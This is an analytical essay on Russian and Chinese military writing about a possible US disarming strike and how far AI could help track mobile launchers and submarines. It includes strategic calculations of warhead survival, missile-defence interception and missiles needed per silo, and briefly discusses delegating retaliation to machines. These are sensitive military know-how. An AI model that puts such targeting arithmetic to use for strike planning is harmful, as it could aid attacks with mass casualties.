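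Satellites could make dispersal less safe. In *Disruptive Technologies as a Source of Strategic Destabilization*, Stefanovich (2025), of the Moscow institute IMEMO, describes very large groups of satellites, with AI to analyse the data they collect, as one of the new technologies spreading into space. Such satellites can help target objects on land and at sea, but he doesn't claim that they can follow mobile launchers continuously. In his discussion of space, he sees the greatest danger in strikes on the nuclear command system, on the ground and in orbit.

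Colonels A. Evsiukov and A. Khriapin of the General Staff academy's strategic studies centre propose using lasers, including the existing Peresvet system, to disrupt an enemy's reconnaissance and command, according to *Lengthening the bridge* (Massicot, 2021), a review of four *Military Thought* articles. Dazzling a satellite as it passed overhead might give a launcher time to move unseen, though the enemy would learn that something nearby was worth hiding.

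Russia's missile submarines are based on the Kola Peninsula, near Norway, and in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast. They can strike the United States from the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, close enough to home for Russian ships, aircraft and attack submarines to protect them. Western navies call these defended waters "bastions". But an enemy knows roughly where to look, and if it gets inside, it has a smaller area to search than the open ocean.

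Only submarines at sea benefit from any of this. If three of Russia's 13 missile submarines were at sea, each with 16 missiles carrying four warheads apiece, they would have 192 warheads between them. The other ten would be in port beside ordinary warships. Arbatov and his co-authors say they share bases to save money and for administrative convenience. They worry that an American attack on the warships could accidentally destroy missile submarines, and that Moscow would mistake it for the start of a disarming strike.

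### The attack that Fazletdinov and Lumpov expect

In March 2023 *Military Thought* published a much fuller account of a disarming strike, by Lieutenant General Igor Fazletdinov and retired colonel V. I. Lumpov. Fazletdinov was first deputy commander of the Strategic Missile Forces, according to *Russian military says it is developing new type of operation* (Pohorilov, 2023). His rank gives the article unusual weight, although the journal prints arguments as well as settled policy. The Italian defence site Difesa Online published long extracts in English that read like a machine translation, so the outline is clear enough but the exact wording isn't reliable.

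Fazletdinov and Lumpov believe that the United States is losing its place as world leader and sees Russia as the main obstacle to keeping it. They expect the United States to attack through a "multi-domain strategic operation". In American usage, multi-domain operations coordinate forces on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. The two officers describe a much larger NATO plan to destroy Russia as a state while preserving its territory and resources.

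The preparatory period would last from a few months to more than a year. Agents and sabotage groups would settle inside Russia, build networks and stay hidden. They would identify and track important targets, and be ready to report them to the attacking air and space forces. This is an old method of finding launchers, and the extracts don't mention AI.

In the main period, the United States would fight for control of the air and space and try to destroy Russia's nuclear forces before they could retaliate. The officers expect a sudden, massed counterforce attack that removes at least 65–70% of those forces. Missile defences would then have to stop at least 35–40%, and an American nuclear strike, as small as possible, would complete Russia's defeat. The United States would keep enough weapons in reserve to deter the other nuclear powers.

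In the final period, US and NATO forces would fight campaigns in the regions bordering Russia, defeat what remained of its army, disarm the country and end its independence.

The extracts give no American source for the percentages. Difesa Online reports that Russian readers of the journal argued over whether it should have printed such figures. Some thought they were meant to confuse Western analysts. The officers may equally have made their own estimate of how much Russia could tolerate losing and attributed it to the Pentagon.

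### What missile defence adds

American missile defences could do little against a full Russian attack, so Russian writers worry mainly about the defences' effect after a US first strike. The table shows this effect for the 1,796 deployed Russian warheads in the FAS estimate, treating them all alike. The last column assumes that defences can destroy 100 warheads, however many arrive.

| Share destroyed in the first strike | Warheads left | Arriving if defences stop 40% | Arriving if defences stop 100 |
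|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 629 | 377 | 529 |
| 70% | 539 | 323 | 439 |
| 90% (Rogozin's claim) | 180 | 108 | 80 |
| 95% | 90 | 54 | none |

Stopping 100 warheads would make little difference to an attack with all 1,796, but it would be enough to stop the roughly 90 left after a first strike that destroyed 95% of them. Interceptors and accurate missiles therefore look far more dangerous together than separately, and a Russian planner has reason to object to a defence system that the United States describes as protection against North Korea.

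The damage to Russia's deterrent in Fazletdinov and Lumpov's scenario depends on what the 35–40% is a share of. If it is a share of the warheads Russia fires back, between about 320 and 410 still arrive. Kaushal and Dolzikova report that American planners in the Cold War thought 400 warheads, and later 200, were needed to do unacceptable damage to the Soviet Union, and they describe Russian standards as roughly similar. By the 200-warhead standard, Russia would still have a working deterrent after the attack. But if the 65% and the 35% are both shares of the original force, they add up to all of it, and no warheads arrive. The translation is ambiguous, but the second reading fits better with the officers' statement that Washington would want a guarantee against retaliation.

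To stop 35–40% of the surviving warheads, the United States would have to shoot down roughly 190 to 250 of them. It had 44 ground-based interceptors for intercontinental missiles in 2023 and would probably fire several at each warhead. Ship-based interceptors might add to these, which helps explain why Russian officers give them so much attention.

Fazletdinov and Lumpov don't think the United States can currently carry out a disarming strike. In their view, it could succeed only if every main part of American strategic power worked together at maximum effectiveness, and Washington would have to give up the idea if any one part failed. They use alarming language, but they treat the strike as something Russia can still prevent.

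### The operation of strategic deterrence forces

Russian military writers' answer to a US disarming strike is an "operation of strategic deterrence forces". South China Morning Post's *Moscow mulls possible use of nuclear arms to fend off US attack* (2023), a Reuters report based on the Russian news agency RIA, quotes their article as calling it "a promising form of the strategic use of the Russian armed forces". The operation would combine nuclear with conventional weapons, and attack with defence.

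The operation would begin by protecting the nuclear forces from the massed attack. The Aerospace Forces, which combine Russia's air force with its air, missile and space defences, would take the lead. Some units of the Strategic Missile Forces would fire at the enemy's missile units and the bases where it stores its precision weapons, so that it could launch fewer. Other troops would hunt saboteurs, guard the launch sites and repair damaged command posts.

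Russia would then attack the American missile defences. Fazletdinov and Lumpov want new "breakthrough" units in the Strategic Missile Forces for this, with hypersonic missiles among their weapons. These units would target the radars, interceptors and control systems that could stop Russia's remaining warheads from reaching the United States. Russia would then retaliate with its surviving nuclear weapons against military, economic and other important targets. The officers would build the retaliating force around the navy's missile submarines, because they expect these to be more likely to survive. Russia would move to each stage once it had achieved what it needed from the previous one, rather than on a timetable.

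Much of this had appeared in *Military Thought* before. In 2019 Major General A. Sterlin, head of the General Staff's main operations directorate, and two co-authors proposed conventional strikes on American missile defences, especially those at sea, so that enough of Russia's retaliation would get through. Massicot also describes a 2021 article in which General Oleg Salyukov, the commander of the Ground Forces, and a colonel called for weapons that could destroy "prompt global strike" systems at the start of a war. Sterlin's group expected nuclear and conventional tasks to become harder to tell apart, and *Lengthening the bridge* suggests that Russian planners might eventually combine them in one operation. Fazletdinov and Lumpov's proposal looks like a version of that idea, with a larger role for their own service.

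A serious weakness is that the enemy would have to recognise what Russia was doing. The Strategic Missile Forces exist to fire nuclear missiles, so an American officer who saw a missile leave a Russian silo towards a missile-defence site couldn't tell whether its warhead was conventional or whether a hundred more missiles would follow. A launch meant to protect Russia's deterrent could therefore provoke a nuclear attack.

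The officers want never to have to carry out the operation. They argue that Washington has to believe that a surprise attack can't destroy enough of Russia's forces, that missile defences can't stop everything that remains, and that any nuclear attack on Russia would bring unacceptable damage. Publishing the plan serves to persuade Washington of this, which is a reason for caution about treating the article as evidence of what Russia would do.

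### The November 2024 policy

Putin approved a new nuclear deterrence policy on 19 November 2024. The Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College published an unofficial English translation with the Russian text, *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024). The policy's list of dangers that nuclear deterrence should neutralise includes most of the weapons in the disarming-strike literature, such as missile defences, cruise missiles, accurate conventional weapons, hypersonic weapons and attack drones. It also includes directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, and missile defences, anti-satellite weapons and strike systems in space.

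The policy doesn't name AI in either language. It lists the weapons that would hit Russia's forces but not surveillance satellites or other means of finding launchers. Its drafters may have thought of surveillance as part of the weapons it guides.

A separate paragraph sets out when Russia might use nuclear weapons:

- it has reliable information that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies;
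- an enemy uses nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against Russia, its allies, or Russian forces and facilities abroad;
- an enemy acts against vital state or military sites, and disabling them would disrupt Russia's nuclear response;
- a conventional attack critically threatens the sovereignty or territory of Russia or Belarus;
- it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles, drones or similar weapons have taken off and crossed the Russian border.

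The ballistic-missile condition permits launch on warning. The condition about vital sites most closely matches the fear of a disarming strike, and it doesn't require the enemy to use nuclear weapons. The American translators call the enemy's act a "strike", but the Russian word, *vozdeistvie*, is broader, meaning roughly "action upon". It could cover a cyberattack or jamming that disabled a command centre without an explosion. The condition about aircraft and drones addresses the air-space war scenario, since it would allow a nuclear response before the weapons reached their targets.

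Russia says it might use nuclear weapons under these conditions, but none of them obliges the president to do so. Analysts disagree about what prompted the changes. Minic (2025), in *Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine*, thinks Moscow lowered its threshold partly to restore the credibility of its nuclear threats during the war, but he gives more weight to the longer-term aim of making up for weaker conventional forces and guarding against a conventional war with NATO. Kaushal and Dolzikova see changes in Russia's declared policy since 2020 as partly a response to growing fear of American counterforce. Both explanations could be true, but the policy's long list of dangers also includes military exercises near the border and new military alliances, so it is weak evidence for any particular fear.

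### The attack on the bomber bases

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine used drones smuggled into Russia to hit several bomber bases. Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov had already listed bombers at airfields as easy targets. The method also resembled the preparatory period described by Fazletdinov and Lumpov, in which hidden networks operate inside Russia, although they expected those networks to find targets for American weapons rather than carry out attacks.

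The raid didn't clearly meet the 2024 policy's conditions for nuclear use. One condition covers aircraft and drones that cross Russia's border, but these drones took off inside Russia. Russia lost some of the bombers in its nuclear forces, but it could still have retaliated with its missiles and submarines. The policy also treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack by both, so Moscow could have blamed Washington or London. Russia didn't use nuclear weapons, which shows that damage to one part of its nuclear forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use. But the raid was far too small to show how Moscow would react to a real attempt to disarm it.

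All the Russian texts discussed here predate the raid, so they can't show what Russian officers concluded from it. Minic, who has studied decades of Russian military journals, newspapers and reference books, reports that access to this literature has become considerably more restricted since 2022. Foreign readers may therefore see little of any debate officers have had about the raid.

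## How much of the Russian fear is about AI?

The published extracts from Fazletdinov and Lumpov's article don't mention AI as a way to find Russian launchers, and Putin's 2024 policy doesn't list it among the dangers to be deterred. Other Russian authors do link AI to the disarming strike. Most of them expect it to improve weapons and sensors they already fear, and they write at least as much about what it could do for Russia's own forces.

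### A better version of older threats

*A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare* (Puranen and Kukkola, 2025) surveys Russian and Chinese military writing on AI from January 2014 to October 2024, groups it into themes, and reduces these to seven "core assumptions" for Russia and six for China. One of the Russian assumptions is that AI affects strategic stability through nuclear command, early warning, missile defence, precision weapons and cyberattacks, all of which would worry a Russian officer even without AI.

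Puranen and Kukkola also write that AI promises to make disarming strikes and strikes on a country's leadership a reality. This is the clearest link between AI and disarming strikes in any of these surveys, but they cite no source for it. They may be summarizing the six works they cite just before it, which include a 2016 article on cyber conflict and a 2021 article in *Military Thought* on the safety of military AI. It's hard to tell which Russian author, if any, put the claim so strongly.

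The European Leadership Network bibliography identifies a narrower concern in Russian writing, that AI-enabled drones could attack nuclear forces or their command. The table draws on unofficial study notes posted on the website Knowt, which summarise more of the articles in the bibliography. Their details may be less reliable than the original.

| Use of AI | Whose forces | Who discusses it | Danger named |
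|---|---|---|---|
| Supplying units with mobile missiles | Russia's | Researchers at the missile forces' academy, 2015 | Orders lost to jamming or nuclear explosions |
| Robotic guards at missile sites | Russia's | Sergei Karakaev, commander of the Strategic Missile Forces | Sabotage units |
| Calculations and fault-finding at warning radars | Russia's | Yury Anoshko, head of a company that works on warning systems | Software errors with irreversible results, if machines made the decisions |
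| Swarms of low-flying cruise missiles | American | Unnamed experts | An attack on Russia's nuclear forces |
| AI weapons in general | Any country's | Vadim Kozyulin, 2018 | Nuclear weapons used for battlefield tasks, and other weapons for strategic ones |
| AI in deterrence | Any country's | Protasov and other defence ministry researchers | A false belief in assured superiority, leading to unintended escalation |

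Only the cruise-missile swarms are specifically an American threat to Russian nuclear forces. They are also a good example of how AI fits into the older fear, because the experts expect the missiles to rearrange themselves in flight. The Russian estimate of 14 cruise missiles for 95% confidence of destroying one silo implies that each missile has roughly a one-in-five chance. An attacker who can't see the results has to fire all 14. If later missiles could tell which silos were already destroyed and switch to others, the average would fall to about five per silo, and Russia's 126 silos would take some 620 missiles instead of 1,764. (This assumes that the missiles arrive one after another and never misjudge the damage, which is generous to the attacker.)

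In his 2025 article on disruptive technologies, Stefanovich expects smarter onboard control systems to make long-range precision weapons more capable. Better accuracy would also sharply reduce the number of weapons needed to destroy each silo. A Russian planner who writes almost entirely about missiles could therefore still be very worried about AI.

Vasily Burenok, a leading specialist, treated the nuclear side of the subject lightly in his April 2021 article in *Military Thought*. He was by then the former head of the defence ministry's 46th institute and president of the Russian Academy of Rocket and Artillery Sciences, according to *Russian Thinking on the Role of AI in Future Warfare* (Fink, 2021). His article lists nine military uses of AI, from maintenance and logistics to reconnaissance, command and propaganda.

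Several of the technologies that Burenok considers worldwide priorities would help someone hunting for launchers or submarines. They include software that identifies targets from sound and images, groups of underwater robots, small satellites controlled by AI, and systems that divide targets among weapons. In Fink's account, Burenok doesn't connect any of them with the survival of Russia's nuclear forces. When he discusses American programmes, he writes about self-learning weapons, defences against enemy autonomy, cyber operations and propaganda. The danger he names is a system that plans its own behaviour and rewrites its own methods, with consequences nobody yet fully understands.

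Burenok had led research on using precision strikes to control escalation more than a decade earlier, so he probably knew the arguments about conventional attack and deterrence. But his article is a seven-page general primer, so its omission of nuclear forces doesn't show that he thinks they are safe. He also complains that Russian writers call ordinary automation "AI". By his definition, AI must cope with incomplete information and situations its programmers didn't foresee, and must improve its own software. Some Russian articles about AI in the nuclear forces describe systems that don't meet that definition.

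### Help for Russia's own missiles

Stefanovich's article for the Russian International Affairs Council gives the fullest account of AI in Russia's nuclear forces. Some of the applications are mundane. A 2015 proposal would automate supplies for mobile missile units, which should also make their communications more reliable under jamming and reduce how much information they have to send. In 2018 researchers described a neural network, software that learns patterns from examples, for predicting when missile equipment would wear out, and tested it on air conditioners.

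Other uses have more to do with surviving an attack. AI could estimate the scale, source and purpose of an incoming strike, help commanders move forces out of its way, and plan the retaliation. It could also guide hypersonic weapons and make decoys and evasive manoeuvres more effective against missile defences. Stefanovich concludes that AI strengthens strategic stability as the Russian Foreign Ministry understands it, which rests on assured retaliation, because it helps Russian weapons survive and get through missile defences.

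The same article discusses recognising targets and distributing warheads among them, which are tasks an American attacker would want to automate too. Stefanovich acknowledges that states see a rival's new capability both as a threat and as something to copy. He doesn't examine the case in which American software locates Russian launchers. His main worries are officers who rely entirely on a machine's conclusions, enemies who tamper with the data behind them, and clashes between different countries' autonomous weapons.

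Those worries are more about how decisions are made than about where weapons are hidden, and Russian officers share them. A passage in the European Leadership Network bibliography describes a missile launch that, according to the study notes, North Korea carried out in March 2022. Radars and command posts detected the launch, but staff analysed its characteristics before deciding whether the detection was valid. Fazletdinov, the general who described the disarming strike, is also among the many military scholars who, according to the notes, insist on keeping people in control of nuclear weapons.

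A possible exception is Perimeter, often called Dead Hand, a Soviet-built backup system for ordering retaliation. Stefanovich says its chain of decisions always includes a human. But he considers a fully automatic retaliatory strike technically feasible, and thinks the idea of delegating authority to machines could return if strategic stability worsened quickly. Fear of an American disarming strike might then lead Russia to use more AI in its own command system, whether or not the Americans relied on AI.

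Colonel General Vladimir Zarudnitskiy, head of the General Staff Academy, also links AI to Russia's response. In a January 2021 article that Fink quotes, he says that new means of confrontation, above all those using AI, are leading to new forms of military action. One of his examples is the "operation of strategic deterrence forces", which Fazletdinov and Lumpov later set out as an answer to the disarming strike.

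### Does it matter what states believe about AI?

*The Impact of AI on Strategic Stability* (Nadibaidze and Miotto, *Journal for Peace and Nuclear Disarmament*, 2023) compares how American and Russian decision-makers talk about military AI. Its American sources are policy documents published from 2014 to 2023 by the White House, the Defense Department and other agencies. Its Russian sources cover 2017 to 2023 and come from the websites of the president, government and defence ministry, and from keyword searches of three news agencies.

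Nadibaidze and Miotto found that each side had portrayed the other's AI as a threat, in keeping with its existing ideas about strategic stability and its distrust of the other. They argued that AI's effect on stability therefore depends both on what the technology can do and on what policymakers believe about it and about their rivals' intentions. Confidence-building measures could in principle reduce the misperceptions, though Nadibaidze and Miotto thought this unlikely after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

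Beliefs matter in peacetime, since a state that overrates its rival's tracking may keep more missiles ready to fire. If Moscow instead wrongly thought its launchers were hidden, it might stay calm, but American leaders who knew better would have a stronger reason to strike in a crisis. Once an attack began, what anyone had believed would not affect whether the launchers survived.

Comparing official language can't separate these influences. Officials have reasons to describe a rival's technology as threatening whatever they privately think, and they would describe it the same way if it really were a threat. A better test would compare people who face the same technology but draw different conclusions. Chinese scholars come close to providing one. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong thought AI left nuclear stability largely unchanged, while Ding Yi and Jiang Tianjiao thought American AI was shifting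 the balance towards attack. They wrote five years apart, so the technology wasn't identical, but their disagreement suggests that the technology doesn't determine what people believe. It doesn't show how those beliefs affect stability, because none of the four controls nuclear weapons.

Horowitz (2026), in the *Texas National Security Review*, puts more weight on the forces themselves and expects the relationship between AI and stability to depend fundamentally on second-strike capabilities. He suggests that the more confident a state is that it could retaliate, the less likely it is to adopt AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. That confidence is also a belief, but it concerns launchers, submarines and warheads, and governments can check it against exercises and intelligence.

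Stefanovich's remark about Perimeter fits Horowitz's argument, and so does Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone. Stefanovich says American missile defences prompted Russia to develop new ways of delivering nuclear weapons, and Poseidon was among those Putin presented in 2018. China is harder to reconcile with the argument, because Wu Riqiang judged China's ability to retaliate far from assured, yet Chinese experts seem generally to agree that people should make the final decision. Either the relationship Horowitz describes is loose, or China's published views are a poor guide to the systems it is building.

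Another difficulty is that states mean different things by deterrence. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2025) explains that Russian "strategic deterrence" continues in peace and war and combines nuclear threats with conventional weapons, information operations and non-military measures. American software built on a narrower idea of deterrence might therefore classify a Russian signal as preparation for an attack, even when working as designed. Zatsepina's argument is conceptual, and she makes no claim about how far Russia has put AI into its nuclear decisions.

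### Why is there so little recent writing on tracking?

Three Russian-language web searches for newer writing turned up little about American AI and mobile launchers. None of them was about submarines, and they didn't examine the text of recent issues of *Military Thought*. The works they did find treat AI or satellites as part of a larger subject:

- Zatsarinny and Ivanov (2025), in *Key Issues in the Implementation of AI Technologies for National Military Security*, discuss military AI in general and stress US policy. Their article appeared in the journal of the academy that Burenok headed.
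- Romashkina (2024), an IMEMO scholar, wrote about US satellite systems in *Спутниковые системы США*, but her subtitle presents them as a matter of "space cyber threats".
- Kokoshin (2024), who was secretary of Russia's Security Council in 1998, names space and cyberspace as the new dimensions of strategic stability, in *Strategic Nuclear and Non-Nuclear Deterrence in Russia's National Security Policy*.

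The war in Ukraine is one possible reason Russian military writers pay little attention to AI's danger to nuclear forces. Puranen and Kukkola report that the war has turned Russian military thought back towards winning large conventional wars, at least for now, and that many Russian scholars see it as a showcase for AI in drones, air defence and electronic warfare. Officers have more urgent subjects to write about than a future American tracking system. But Burenok had already left out the danger to nuclear forces a year before the invasion, so the war can't be the whole explanation.

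Russian authors may also trust Russia's large arsenal. Kokoshin stresses that retaliation is much stronger if Russia fires before the attack lands, and he measures the value of early warning by the number of extra warheads that firing early would save. If an attack destroyed 90% of the roughly 892 warheads on Russia's land-based missiles, about 90 would remain. Launching on warning could in principle also use most of the other 800. Any American ability to track launchers would matter less if the missiles were fired before the attack arrived, although low-flying cruise missiles might give too little warning for that.

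Confidence still doesn't fit well with how anxiously these authors describe a disarming strike. Russia also depends more than China on mobile launchers, which make up about 61% of its intercontinental missile launchers (198 of 324), compared with 28% of China's (132 of 475). If the amount of writing depended only on the danger, Russians should be writing about tracking at least as much as the Chinese.

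Russian experts seem to have focused on other technologies. Nadibaidze and Miotto cite a late-2021 survey in which most Russian experts regarded space weapons as the main factor affecting strategic stability. Missile defence and cruise missiles are also long established in Russian doctrine, so an author can add AI to a discussion of either without treating it as a separate threat.

Secrecy would better explain why technical details are missing than why a subject is missing altogether, because editors let Fazletdinov and Lumpov publish percentages for the destruction of Russia's nuclear forces. The restrictions on foreign access since 2022 are a more serious problem.

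The limits of the searches probably account for much of the apparent gap after 2024. Puranen and Kukkola used a specialised database of Russian military periodicals and found authors connecting AI with nuclear deterrence up to October 2024. Moscow's civilian specialists are still publishing. *Стратегический обзор 2025* ("Strategic Review 2025"; Bogdanov, Dobreva and colleagues, 2026), a 362-page volume for IMEMO and a Foreign Ministry university, includes work by Stefanovich and Romashkina. The lighter emphasis before 2024 is better established, since it appears both in Burenok's article and in the European Leadership Network's wider collection, though a bibliography devoted to nuclear command would tend to miss articles about finding launchers.

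### Chinese and Russian emphasis compared

Russia seems at first to be the more worried country in Puranen and Kukkola's comparison. Two of the seven Russian assumptions they list are about deterrence and national sovereignty, while none of the six Chinese ones is about nuclear deterrence. They also find that Russian scholars see AI more as a threat than an opportunity. Many Chinese scholars hope AI will let China overtake the United States militarily, even if only a small part of its forces adopts it first.

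In the specialised nuclear literature, Chinese authors describe how software might recognise a launcher, predict its route or help a drone follow a submarine, and they argue about whether it could work. The Russian authors surveyed here offer nothing as detailed about finding launchers or submarines. They calculate in detail how many missiles it takes to destroy a silo and how many warheads would get past American defences.

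Russian authors are more likely than Chinese authors to mention nuclear deterrence when they write about AI, even though Chinese authors are more likely to mention AI when they write about losing their deterrent. China produces a vast amount of writing on AI in war, most of it about robots, command and data, so nuclear worries are a small part of it. In Russia, nuclear deterrence is so central to military thought that a survey of writing on almost any new weapon would find mentions of it.

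Ding and Jiang begin with American AI and ask what it could do to Chinese forces. Russian officers usually begin with an American air and missile campaign and mention AI, if at all, as a way to make the missiles more accurate, the defences more effective or the cyberattacks faster. If AI progress stopped, much of the Chinese argument about continuous tracking would weaken, but the Russian disarming-strike scenario would barely change.

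Chinese and Russian writers also differ on the use of AI in their own forces. Chinese military authors look forward to a "hybrid intelligence" of people and machines. Two of them, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, imagine AGI (artificial general intelligence, which would match or exceed people at most intellectual work) eventually commanding whole formations. Russian authors generally want AI to support commanders and expect autonomous combat robots to take 10 to 15 years to develop.

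The contrast may come partly from the writers' professions. International-relations scholars, who can speculate about technology that doesn't exist yet, write much of the Chinese discussion of AI and second-strike forces. The most detailed Russian accounts of the disarming strike come from officers and engineers who deal with existing weapons. *A comparative analysis of the United States and China's experience*, published in a Russian university journal, treats military AI mainly as a contest between those two countries, as many Russian authors do. Even so, Puranen and Kukkola find that fear of falling behind the United States shapes both Chinese and Russian thinking, and they expect a change in American views of military AI to alter both.

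## How urgent do these writers think the threat is?

A writer can believe that AI might expose a country's nuclear forces without expecting it to happen soon. One who thought the danger was pressing might put a date on it, claim that the United States already had the capability, call for immediate action, or rank AI above other threats to the deterrent. These signs don't always appear together. For example, the Chinese naval officers who think US sensors would very probably detect a submarine leaving port treat the danger as present, but they weren't writing about American AI.

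### Dates

None of the Chinese texts discussed so far gives a year by which AI would let the United States track China's launchers or submarines. The firm dates in Chinese planning for military AI are deadlines for the PLA itself. *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (Stokes, 2024), which is testimony to a US congressional commission, lists several. Xi wants the PLA to have basically completed its modernisation by 2035 and to be "world-class" by mid-century. A goal set in 2020 calls for faster progress by 2027 on three stages of modernisation at once, the last of which is adopting AI. These deadlines suggest that China fears falling behind, but they don't suggest a particular fear for its missiles.

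The writers may consider the threat urgent even though they give no date for it, because nuclear forces take so long to replace. Suppose China started designing a submarine in 2026, took 15 years to get it to sea and kept it in service for 30. A breakthrough in detection in 2050 would leave the submarine exposed for 21 of those 30 years, so its designers would have to worry about it now.

Americans have made this argument about their own submarines. In an undated paper on international security, OpenAI supposes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing improve ten times as fast. By 2040, sensing would have advanced as much as it would in a century at the old pace, and the last of the twelve submarines the US Navy is planning would not yet have gone on its first deployment. OpenAI offers the tenfold figure as an assumption to start a discussion, not as a forecast.

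### Crediting the United States with too much

Some Chinese authors have written as if American military AI were more advanced than it was. CSET's *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities* (2020) examines how AI would affect military capabilities and strategic stability according to 58 journal articles published from 2016 to 2020 by PLA officers, defence-industry engineers and academics at leading Chinese universities.

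CSET found that these authors expected AI to undermine strategic stability, both in general and between China and the United States. They argued most often that AI could lead to miscalculation or escalation, and that it could reduce a country's ability to retaliate. (This ranks the arguments against each other. It doesn't follow that most of the 58 articles made either one.)

They were particularly worried that American AI could overwhelm China's air defences, make its command networks easier to attack, or leave it less time to respond to an imminent attack. They traced these dangers mainly to an American anti-ship missile, software that finds and exploits weaknesses in computer networks, and software for training and decision support. These American systems threatened China's defences and command more than the concealment of its missiles, since none of them would find a hidden launcher.

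These writers also tended to overestimate American military AI, and sometimes cited outdated or inaccurate projections of US spending and deployments. This could happen when an American agency announces that it hopes to field a system, a Chinese author cites the plan, and a later author describes the system as already fielded.

CSET compares the result to the Cold War "missile gap". In the late 1950s, many Americans believed the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in intercontinental missiles, until satellite photographs showed that it wasn't. The United States still built a thousand Minuteman missiles in the following years. A mistaken belief about a rival can have lasting effects. CSET found that Chinese experts frequently use their country's lag behind the United States to justify faster research and more investment.

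CSET judged the overestimates against open reporting, so it can't rule out that some authors had guessed correctly about a secret programme. Its findings also date from a time when China's arsenal was much smaller, which made a fear of being unable to retaliate easier to justify.

### Doubts about China's own AI

A later CSET study, *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick 2024), looked at how Chinese experts saw their own side. Bresnick searched the CNKI database with pairs of keywords, read in full the 130 articles from 2020 to 2022 that dealt with military AI, and then focused on 59 that discussed obstacles to developing or using it. Authors from the PLA or its academies wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The other 11 had no stated affiliation or didn't fit these groups.

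Most of the authors he cites thought that new technologies could damage strategic stability by making pre-emptive strikes more common, encouraging arms races and making escalation harder to control. Some worried that cyber and autonomous weapons might be used to attack nuclear weapons, their delivery vehicles or their command systems. Most also believed that the United States was ahead in military AI. At least three-quarters of the 59 articles appeared in journals run by the PLA, the defence industry or other parts of the government, so these views were at least acceptable to those institutions.

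The two CSET studies can't show whether the fear grew between 2016 and 2022. Bresnick picked articles because they discussed China's obstacles, and people who dwell on them are presumably more likely to think the United States is ahead. He also treated a recommendation to develop some technology as evidence that the author thought the PLA lacked it, reasoning that open criticism of the PLA can harm a career. This is sensible, but he may have counted some ordinary suggestions for progress as admissions of weakness.

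These authors describe problems with Chinese AI that make an American tracking system look further off. China hasn't fought a war in over four decades, so they worry that it has too little combat data to train intelligent weapons. Data from exercises may not resemble data from a real war, and an enemy's deceptions make it hard to label battlefield data correctly. Sensors work poorly in complicated terrain and can't easily distinguish military ships from civilian ones in crowded water, and some authors consider China's underwater sensors inadequate.

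An American system for hunting launchers would run into most of the same problems. The United States has fought many recent wars, but none required it to find Chinese missile crews in hiding. Bresnick notes that the US military seems to be contending with several of the same obstacles. A Chinese engineer who knows how badly such software can fail at home has some reason to doubt that the American version works, although one who believes the United States has a large lead may not doubt it.

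Bresnick also wrote about Chinese fears of escalation for Lawfare, a US website on law and national security. According to PLA guidance from 2013, measured escalation could even serve political aims, and Chinese strategists have been confident that they could manage a crisis. But in a review of more than 50 academic articles, Bresnick found many experts afraid that AI could cause rapid and uncontrollable escalation, possibly to nuclear war. He may well have used some of the same articles in his CSET study, so this isn't necessarily separate evidence. Two badly designed systems could cause such escalation by misreading each other, even if every Chinese missile stayed hidden.

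### Calls to hurry

Chinese authors use the word "urgent" mostly when writing about competition. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*, a study of 140 Chinese articles, opens with a 2017 text by Wang Li, of the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group. Wang wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" in military AI because the United States was trying to widen its lead through the "Third Offset Strategy", a Pentagon effort to keep ahead of rivals with new technology. Wang was asking for more research on AI weapons, which the company might expect to supply, rather than for better ways to hide missiles.

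The writers Bresnick studied take a similar position. They call AI a "double-edged sword", yet they seem to favour developing it because they think it gives the PLA its best chance of winning a future war. At least one explicitly recommends caution in using AI militarily.

PLA purchases are a rough check on these priorities. Stokes cites CSET research on 343 equipment contracts, which found seven areas of interest for AI: autonomous vehicles, surveillance, maintenance and logistics, information and electronic warfare, training, command, and automatic target recognition. The list doesn't include protecting nuclear forces, but the most sensitive nuclear contracts would probably be secret, and electronic warfare could include jamming an American radar searching for launchers.

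Chinese and American experts together made the clearest recent demand for government action on AI and nuclear weapons. In September 2026, according to the news site AsiaOne, members of a dialogue between the two countries urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network. They were worried about minutes of confusion over who had attacked, a different danger from a planned disarming strike. Their work helps inform official talks, so the appeal may reach people who can act on it.

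### The *New York Times* review

The most recent survey of Chinese writing is a *New York Times* article of 23 November 2026 by Chris Buckley, the newspaper's chief China correspondent. According to Stanciuc, Buckley reviewed more than 100 recent Chinese studies by military and civilian researchers and spoke to experts and former US officials.

Buckley found that Chinese researchers worry that AI could help US forces detect, track and strike China's nuclear missiles faster, and that China might fall behind in using AI itself. The Taiwanese news site United Daily News reports that China's missile forces are watching US Strategic Command, which oversees American nuclear missiles and has said it wants to use AI to improve its decisions. Chinese analysts also study how the US military uses AI to coordinate conventional forces and choose targets. Stokes told the *Times* that the American lead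 in advanced chips adds to the worry.

Some Chinese studies of the Rocket Force examine how AI could help its ballistic missiles and hypersonic weapons get past an enemy's defences. A writer on this subject may be worried about American missile defence, or may simply want a better missile.

The press accounts describe nearly all of this as something that could happen. According to the United Daily News, an AI breakthrough could let armed forces find and attack nuclear weapons more quickly. Clubic's *La dissuasion nucléaire chinoise face à l'IA américaine* presents the claim about 90-second decisions as a scenario. The most explicit statement of urgency in the coverage comes from an American, Melanie Sisson, who told the *Times* that talk of AI killing everyone remains abstract until someone names a mechanism. She considers nuclear weapons one of the most likely mechanisms and says this is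 why the matter is so urgent.

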